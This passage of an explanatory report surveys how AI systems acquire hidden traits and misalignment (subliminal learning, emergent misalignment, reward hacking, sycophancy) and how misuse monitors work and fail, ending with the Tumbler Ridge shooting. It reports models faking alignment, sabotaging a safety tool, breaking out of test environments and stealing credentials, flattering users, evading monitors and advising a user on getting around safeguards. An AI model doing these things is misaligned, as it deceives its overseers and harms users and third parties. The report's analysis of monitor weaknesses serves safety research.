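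*δ*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves it where it is. The argument depends on both models starting from the same *θ*. It also covers only one small step, and doesn't say how strongly a trait will show up in the student's behaviour.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model could pass a trait to another through paraphrases that preserved the meaning of ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained a separate copy on paraphrases from a model with no favourite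 animal.

The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points relative to the comparison model, and its preference for eagles by 11. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted dolphins or eagles, the student's preference for them still rose, by 18 and 13 points. A curator who included text opposing a trait might therefore still pass the trait on. But the experiments covered only animal preferences in one small model, and no human checked the paraphrases for subtle differences in meaning.

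### How closely related must the models be?

The obvious precaution is to use a teacher unrelated to the student. Early experiments suggested that this would work, and *Subliminal learning is steering vector distillation* (2026) likewise reports that number sequences from an OLMo model did not transmit a preference for cats, dogs or tigers to a Qwen model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments on small models and found exceptions, which they report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased one. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase when it did.

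| Teacher and student | Exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using an unrelated teacher usually reduces the effect greatly but doesn't rule it out. In one run, two models with different starting parameters and data order still produced an increase of 61 points. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest results between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at modelling language.

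The precaution looks weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. There, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students didn't consistently learn more from a teacher of their own kind. Developers increasingly use this form of training. A text filter has little to catch, because the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probabilities.

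Some researchers think subliminal learning is too fragile to matter much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found no effect when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The effect also tended to disappear when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, differed between training and testing. In one experiment, the student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested with an empty one. That is close to the 9% for a model without the training.

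*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, contradicts the first part of that argument. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. With full fine-tuning, the student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when the dataset was much larger. The researchers had expected methods that limit how much a model changes to weaken the effect, but these methods strengthened it. Small adapters and large datasets are both common choices, and either could therefore make the problem worse.

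The dependence on the system prompt seems real. A trait that appears only under certain instructions will do less harm on average, but a tester who uses different instructions may miss it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It tracked seven traits as models trained on their predecessors' output over several generations, and found that the traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

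### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model for undesirable traits. This is sensible, but developers can only test for traits they have thought of.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. A developer has one teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. Number lists, news summaries and mathematics require different skills, so the parameter changes also differ. If the teacher's trait enters every dataset in much the same way, its contribution to those changes should be more consistent than that of the task skills.

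The method looks for that consistency. It calculates the average parameter change, Δ̄, and a matrix *S* that describes how the changes vary between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

*S*⁻¹Δ̄

When the directions vary independently, this means dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes an average of 1 with a variance of 0.01, while a useful skill contributes an average of 5 with a variance of 5. The skill is larger in the ordinary average, but after the division the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1.

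The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks and teacher models with preferences for various animals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount eliminated the animal preference and left task performance about the same. When they moved the model much further along the direction, it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait this way.

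This is a useful screening tool, but a negative result is hard to interpret. The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, and a person has to judge what it means. It would probably miss a trait that enters the datasets unevenly. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less dangerous because the student won't acquire it reliably. That seems right about average harm, but a trait that rarely appears can still cause a severe failure. They tested only animal preferences in one model and left backdoors to future work.

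### When narrow training spreads

Sometimes the fault is visible in the training data but seems too minor to explain the model's later behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about hurting people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

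The control experiments suggest that the flaws in the code weren't solely responsible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. A natural explanation is that secretly giving users flawed code fits a general tendency to harm people, while providing it for a lesson doesn't. A classifier that examines only the code can't distinguish the two cases.

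The effect is less widespread than the first reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two became consistently more misaligned than versions trained on secure code. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so tests on small models may give false reassurance.

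When asked to continue "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of the larger model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could stop before it became statistically significant and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This takes little extra work, and developers should probably try it. But each comparison used the average score of 720 answers per model, each rated from 0 to 10. An average that hasn't changed significantly can't show that very harmful answers are rarer than about one in 10,000.

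Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also have very different problems, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows by comparing eight open-weight models across thirteen training sets and eight kinds of bad behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about apparent cures. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but a reported rapid recovery after training on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

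### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the instruction asks for insecure code, training on insecure answers is less likely to make the model harmful in general, because the request already accounts for them. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in one experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, though targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

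When every example carries the same instruction, the model never sees the desired behaviour without the unwanted request, so it may learn the desired behaviour less well. The bad behaviour can also still appear under other prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied training sets in which most examples contain both something useful and something harmful. An answer might use financial terms correctly but give dangerous advice. Filtering out every such example would leave very little data.

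Their method picks out a small group of examples that are almost certainly clean and pairs them with varied, ordinary prompts. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The researchers tried this on six combinations of models and traits. Clean examples made up 5% of the data but were repeated to fill 25% of the training. On average, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation, and the models kept more of the desired behaviour. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three experiments involving harmful advice.

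Of the two possible sorting errors, putting harmful answers among the supposedly clean ones increased the unwanted behaviour substantially, while putting clean answers among the inoculated ones hardly changed it. In a set of 10,000 examples with 500 marked as clean, each harmful answer wrongly included in the 500 appears about five times as often in training, with no instruction to explain it. A clean answer among the inoculated ones merely shows good behaviour alongside an unnecessary instruction. A developer should therefore mark an example as clean only when very confident, even if few examples qualify.

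This makes much better use of an imperfect classifier than ordinary filtering does, since the classifier only has to be right about a small part of the data. But training on entirely clean data still made the unwanted behaviour less common across the full range of ordinary prompts. The model also keeps the ability to behave badly when asked, which the researchers could weaken but not remove.

### Cheating that no document taught

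Reward hacking occurs when a model in reinforcement learning gets a high score by unintended means. For instance, a coding task might count a program as correct if no test reports an error, and the model might discover that ending the program before the tests run gets full marks. Training then reinforces that trick, even if no document in the corpus recommends it.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined the wider consequences of a model learning to cheat during training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments used in developing Claude. Misalignment rose sharply across their tests when the model learned to cheat, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model pretended to be aligned and cooperated with imaginary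 criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes. The researchers had not trained it to lie or commit sabotage.

After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when programming. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that cheating is allowed, worked much better. It greatly reduced the wider misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

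*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced both results in a Llama model, using 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed did not develop the problem. The study's synthetic documents, which presented reward hacking as acceptable, made the problem worse, even though the model's answers to questions agreed with them. Inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning helped, although another research group found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested such a prompt on two smaller Qwen models. The models cheated almost every time during training, but hardly ever once the prompt was removed.

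The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks before training, but developers have to find the loopholes first. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what might happen without that effort in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. One simulation resembled a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

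The model looked aligned in tests that offered no clear grader to satisfy and no reward for misbehaving, so it could get an excellent average score on an audit made up mostly of such tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible contributor to recent security incidents, but do not show that it caused them. They recommend attacking the training tasks to find loopholes, monitoring models during training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the effects of any cheating that gets through.

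### A harmful update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Inspecting the thumbs-up data for harmful material wouldn't have solved this, because the problem lay in what people tended to reward and how much influence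 their ratings had.

The update did well in automated tests before release. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on small groups. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

A made-up example shows how the user tests could look good despite harmful answers. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves someone in distress, and the new model gives harmful encouragement in a fifth of those. A test of 10,000 conversations would include 50 such conversations and 10 harmful answers. If five of those ten users changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, overall approval would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, and a slightly friendlier tone in other conversations could easily hide that drop. If all ten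 users enjoyed the encouragement, approval would not fall at all. A larger test would measure average approval more precisely, but it would still measure approval rather than harm.

OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It then committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but they won't catch a new behaviour nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI also committed to letting testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements look good, which could help with unmeasured behaviours if someone notices them in time.

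## How does monitoring work, and how much can it catch?

Some faults survive even careful data curation, and some people will ask for help with dangerous projects however well the developer trained the model. Monitors give the developer another chance to stop harm while the model is in use. In published tests, good monitors catch most harmful material, and the newest ones add little to the cost of running a model. But severe misuse is so rare that nearly all alerts about it are likely to be false. Developers also can't easily tell how many severe cases a monitor misses, because cases nobody flags usually go uncounted.

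### What a monitor reads, and how

A monitor may read only the user's prompt, or also the model's answer and the rest of the conversation. If the model is acting as an agent, the monitor can also read its actions, such as commands and file changes, and its chain of thought. Some monitors also use the account's history, which can help distinguish a virology student from someone planning an attack.

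The simplest monitors are word lists and fixed patterns. They are fast and always give the same result for the same text, but they ignore context. A list that includes "anthrax" will flag ordinary questions from veterinarians and historians.

A trained classifier is usually a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text breaks the rules. One example, Meta's Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters. Developers can also give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask whether a conversation complies with it. This takes little preparation but a lot of computation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

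A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. For each token, the model has already computed a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function that maps any number into that range. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alert. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

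Training a probe to judge an answer is harder when the model is still writing it. The training labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic solve this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alert.

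The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, and that probes may generalize poorly to unfamiliar or more complex cases.

### When it reads, and what happens next

A monitor can check a prompt before the model answers, check the answer as the model writes it, or check the record afterwards. Checking during the answer lets the system stop harmful text partway through, but it may make users wait.

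*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured that wait for a probe built at Reflection AI. The system releases each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 people using a model that runs on four chips, the typical delay before the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text. Giving the probe its own chip cut that loss to 0.6%, but output per chip fell by about a fifth because the system then used five chips instead of four.

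Reading the record afterwards doesn't slow the user down and leaves time for a more thorough check, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

Developers match the response to the seriousness of the alert. They can block an answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer, ban the account or, in severe cases, inform the police. OpenAI also uses milder responses. Users can retry a request on a less capable model when safeguards interrupt harmless work on GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as potentially high-risk.

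A developer can use a more sensitive monitor when the response to an alarm is mild. The developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one delays a biologist by ten seconds, but a wrongful ban could make the biologist lose weeks of work.

### One hundred severe conversations in a billion

Suppose a service handles one billion conversations a day, of which 100 involve severe misuse. A monitor that uses little compute has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be good results for most published monitors. It catches 95 of the 100 severe conversations but also flags about a million harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 10,500 is correct. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each alert, the developer would need about 31,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

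The developer therefore adds a more thorough monitor, which reads only the conversations that the first one flagged. It has a recall of 90% and the same false-positive rate as the first. If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain each day. Now 34 reviewers can handle the work, and one alert in 13 is correct. But the system misses 14 severe conversations a day (more than 5,000 a year) instead of five.

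The developer could instead act whenever either monitor raises an alert. This catches almost everything but nearly doubles the false alarms.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Severe conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 95 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Both monitors must flag | 86 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Either monitor can flag | 99.5 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |

Developers can reduce misses in a two-step system by making the first monitor more sensitive, since its false alarms only lead to another automated check. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's probe, for instance, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In the imaginary service, that would be 55 million conversations a day.

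Standard test scores tend to hide the problem of false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies monitors that look for agents following an attacker's instructions. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. But at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of runs were attacks, and only 0.4% if 0.1% of runs were. Its precision also depended on the type of harmless run, since it flagged 12% of ordinary ones and 39% of those chosen because they resembled attacks.

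For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that a monitor's F1 score indicates little about its performance in real use. Test sets contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does. The paper also notes that if a monitor gives its highest score to 0.1% of harmless conversations, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below 0.1% unless the monitor flags nothing. This can matter when the monitor is a language model that rates harm on a coarse scale.

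### When two monitors make the same mistakes

The example assumed that the two monitors' errors were independent, but monitors often misjudge the same conversations. Both may wrongly flag a virologist's questions, for instance. If the second, more thorough monitor confirmed 5% of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 0.1%, it would produce 50,000 false alerts a day, enough to occupy almost 1,600 reviewers.

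When two monitors miss the same conversations, the effect depends on whether both must flag a conversation or either can act alone. Suppose the five severe conversations that the cheap monitor misses each day are among the ten that the thorough one would miss. If both must flag a conversation, this overlap helps, and the system catches 90 severe conversations a day instead of 86. If either can act alone, the overlap hurts, and five severe conversations get through each day instead of one every two days.

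In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes, on 647 harmful requests and found that they tended to miss the same ones. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 had more misses in common than independent errors would predict. On 344 requests that the model answered in some versions but not others, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% for the single monitor. When Karne allowed the single monitor the same number of false alarms, it missed only 116, so most of the pair's apparent benefit came from flagging more prompts.

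The monitors were also better at catching requests that the model would have refused anyway, so a monitor's overall recall can overstate how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals. Further training raised one monitor's recall from 24% to 89% on requests the model did answer, but it also produced more false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a separate text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Developers probably gain more from monitors that work in different ways than from several of the same kind.

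### What developers have published

The companies that run these systems have published some results, but the results measure different things. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's warheads, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe is a successor that needs less compute. Google and Reflection AI use probes to detect misuse of models in cyberattacks.

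| Monitor | Harm caught in tests | Harmless or ordinary use flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and NNSA, nuclear | 94.8% of harmful synthetic prompts | None of the harmless synthetic prompts | Not given |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Blocked most attacks in automated tests | 0.38 points more refusals in 5,000 real conversations | 23.7% more computing |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attack attempts | 0.05% of real queries, including any correct blocks | About 3.5% of the older system's overhead |
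| Kramár and colleagues | 91% of short attacks, 74% of attacks over several turns | 0.7% of 33,132 ordinary short prompts | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor |
| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% of 25,004 harmful passages | 5.4% of 3,454 harmless test sessions; 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% to 4.8% less output at 64 users |

The nuclear classifier flagged no harmless prompts in Anthropic's test, but the test had too few of them to show that false positives are very rare. Anthropic says the test contained "hundreds" of prompts and that the classifier labelled 96.2% of them correctly. Together with the 94.8% detection rate, this implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Even if there were 999 prompts, only about 270 were harmless. By the rule of three, with no false positives among 270 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.1%.

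The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations. News from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those discussions. Another system, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, then correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the testers sent or how many the classifier missed.

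Other small tests have the same problem. *SITO* (2026) checked a commercial text-safety service and found no false alarms in three of six categories, with 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each. According to the paper, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3.2%, and at that rate only one alert in five would be correct. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, three language-model monitors flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions at their strictest setting. Their true false-alarm rate could still be 0.12%, which would mean 1.2 million false alarms a day in a service with a billion conversations a day.

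The successor to Constitutional Classifiers adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with the 23.7% that Anthropic first reported for the older system. It is less clear how much the new system reduces refusals. The 0.38-point increase in refusals reported for the older system in 2025 amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries. The new system refused 0.05%, slightly more than two intermediate designs that cost far more to run.

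The evidence that the new system resists attacks better is also limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got it to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. The older design had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would have turned up about 3.7, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but one weakness is too few to say by how much. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the same programme hadn't found one for an intermediate version either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

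The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. The paper lists 918 short attacks and 320 longer ones in its test sets, but the published percentages fit sets of about 430 and 260 better. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

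The choice of threshold also reflects the developer's goals. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting suits a service where almost every coding request is harmless and most attacks are minor. A developer worried about a single catastrophic attack would need to weight missed attacks much more heavily and accept many more interruptions.

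In Alfano and colleagues' results, the average again improved much more than the worst cases. They replayed successful attacks on Reflection AI's model and checked which ones the probe would have flagged by the end of the model's response. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, a reduction of 93%. But at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, down from 77 without monitoring. The attackers had also received no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

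### What a clean record can show

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then one of OpenAI's most capable models. It read each full conversation, including the agent's actions and chain of thought. IT Brief Australia reports that it covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own plan.

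This is much better evidence than a test of a few hundred prompts, because the sessions were real work. But what it proves depends on the monitor's recall for the most severe behaviour, which nobody knows. If there were *K* severe sessions and the monitor had an independent chance *r* of catching each one, the chance that it missed them all is

(1 − *r*)ᴷ

The table shows the largest *K* for which that chance is still at least 5%.

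| Recall for severe sessions | Severe sessions that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The formula doesn't include the number of sessions. Monitoring ten times as many would lower the upper limit on the rate of severe behaviour, but we would learn nothing more about the monitor's recall.

OpenAI offers one check on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, as well as some they had not. This is reassuring about behaviour that people notice, but the worst cases may be the ones that employees are least likely to spot, especially if a model is trying to hide what it is doing.

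A better check is to plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught all 59 of 59, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of such cases. Running 59 tests is feasible, but it is hard to make the planted cases resemble severe behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and to repeat the exercise as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by internal monitors when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

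The uncovered 0.1% would amount to tens of thousands of sessions out of tens of millions. Most come from unusual or local setups, where an agent might behave differently or have different permissions, so they are not a random sample. Still, few companies have published any coverage figures, and 99.9% is impressive.

### Harm that no single conversation shows

Some harm builds up slowly. A chatbot might encourage a person's delusion a little each day for months without writing any one message that a monitor would flag. Long-running agents create a similar problem within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

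OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session to ask the user to review it. The company tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

Developers can also look for patterns across an account's conversations, as OpenAI does with automated systems. Combining many weak signals helps, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of conversations from an ordinary user and 3% from someone slowly planning an attack. Over 300 conversations, the ordinary user would average three flags and the attacker nine. If the developer investigated every account with at least nine flags, it would find a little over half of the attackers, but it would also investigate nearly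 4,000 of every million ordinary users with 300 conversations.

This kind of search requires the developer to keep records of what people say. Many users reasonably don't want this, because their conversations can include medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets. The Forum acknowledges that extensive logging raises serious privacy concerns, as does letting employees read flagged conversations.

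Privacy also makes monitors harder to test. Anthropic couldn't show users' conversations to the NNSA, and the agency couldn't share classified knowledge with Anthropic, so they relied on synthetic prompts. OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content by rerunning past ChatGPT conversations, but it included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and they may differ from other users. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, which matter most for severe harm.

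Even a correct alert can come too late to prevent harm. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, human reviewers receive the more serious alerts within 30 minutes, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. IT Brief Australia reports that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. The developer would then have to decide how many harmless actions it was willing to delay.

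### Models that no developer can watch

All of these systems work only if whoever does the monitoring controls the computers that run the model. Once a company releases an open-weight model, it can't see the prompts or answers from private copies, and it has no accounts to ban. If it later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

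Businesses that build products on open-weight models can add their own monitors, using free tools such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines several detection methods to protect agents. A hosting company can also monitor the models it runs for customers. These measures protect the public from many ordinary failures, since most people use a model through someone else's product, but they don't cover a person who runs the model at home and chooses not to install a monitor.

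For open-weight models, developers therefore have to rely much more on what they do before release, including filtering the training data. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a determined user can sometimes undo the effects of that filtering with little effort, and no monitor would detect this if the user ran the model privately.

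## What has happened when monitors raised an alarm or were not running?

Four things have to go right for a monitor to stop harm. The monitor must be running where the trouble starts (coverage), and it must flag the right conversation or action (detection). Someone must then see how serious the alert is (judgement), and the developer must take a step that works in time (response). Tests of monitors mostly measure detection. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of use and detects 95% of the severe cases there, people judge 80% of those alerts correctly, and their response works 80% of the time. The developer then stops 60% of the severe cases. Raising detection to 100% would increase that only to 63%.

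Those percentages are invented, but three cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the other steps deserve at least as much attention as recall. Two involve deaths, and much of the public record comes from lawsuits in which the two sides disagree.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban, but no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

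Staff reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI deactivated the account. The company considered alerting the police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold, according to its statement in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

In April 2026, OpenAI said its rule was to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, so a reviewer who took "imminent" literally could have followed such a rule without reporting the future killer to the police.

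A lower threshold would catch more attackers, but it would also send the police to many more harmless people. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners will later attack someone.

| Rule | Accounts referred to police | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Looser | 1,000 | 4 | 250 |
| Refer every banned account | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

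In this made-up example, loosening the strict rule finds two more attackers, with 450 extra referrals for each. Many people would accept that to stop a mass shooting. Finding the fifth attacker takes another 9,000 referrals, which is much harder to defend. A police visit may also fail to prevent an attack, and it can do harm. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the victims, mentions the argument that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

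The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the shooting. The police would have had eight months to look into her if the company had told them in June, though nobody can say what they would have done.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. However, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI's figures suggest that the model often detected a problem, but a refusal only withholds one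 answer. If some of those refusals came on her second account, OpenAI had a strong warning sign that didn't lead anyone to connect the account with the earlier ban.

### Who decided not to call?

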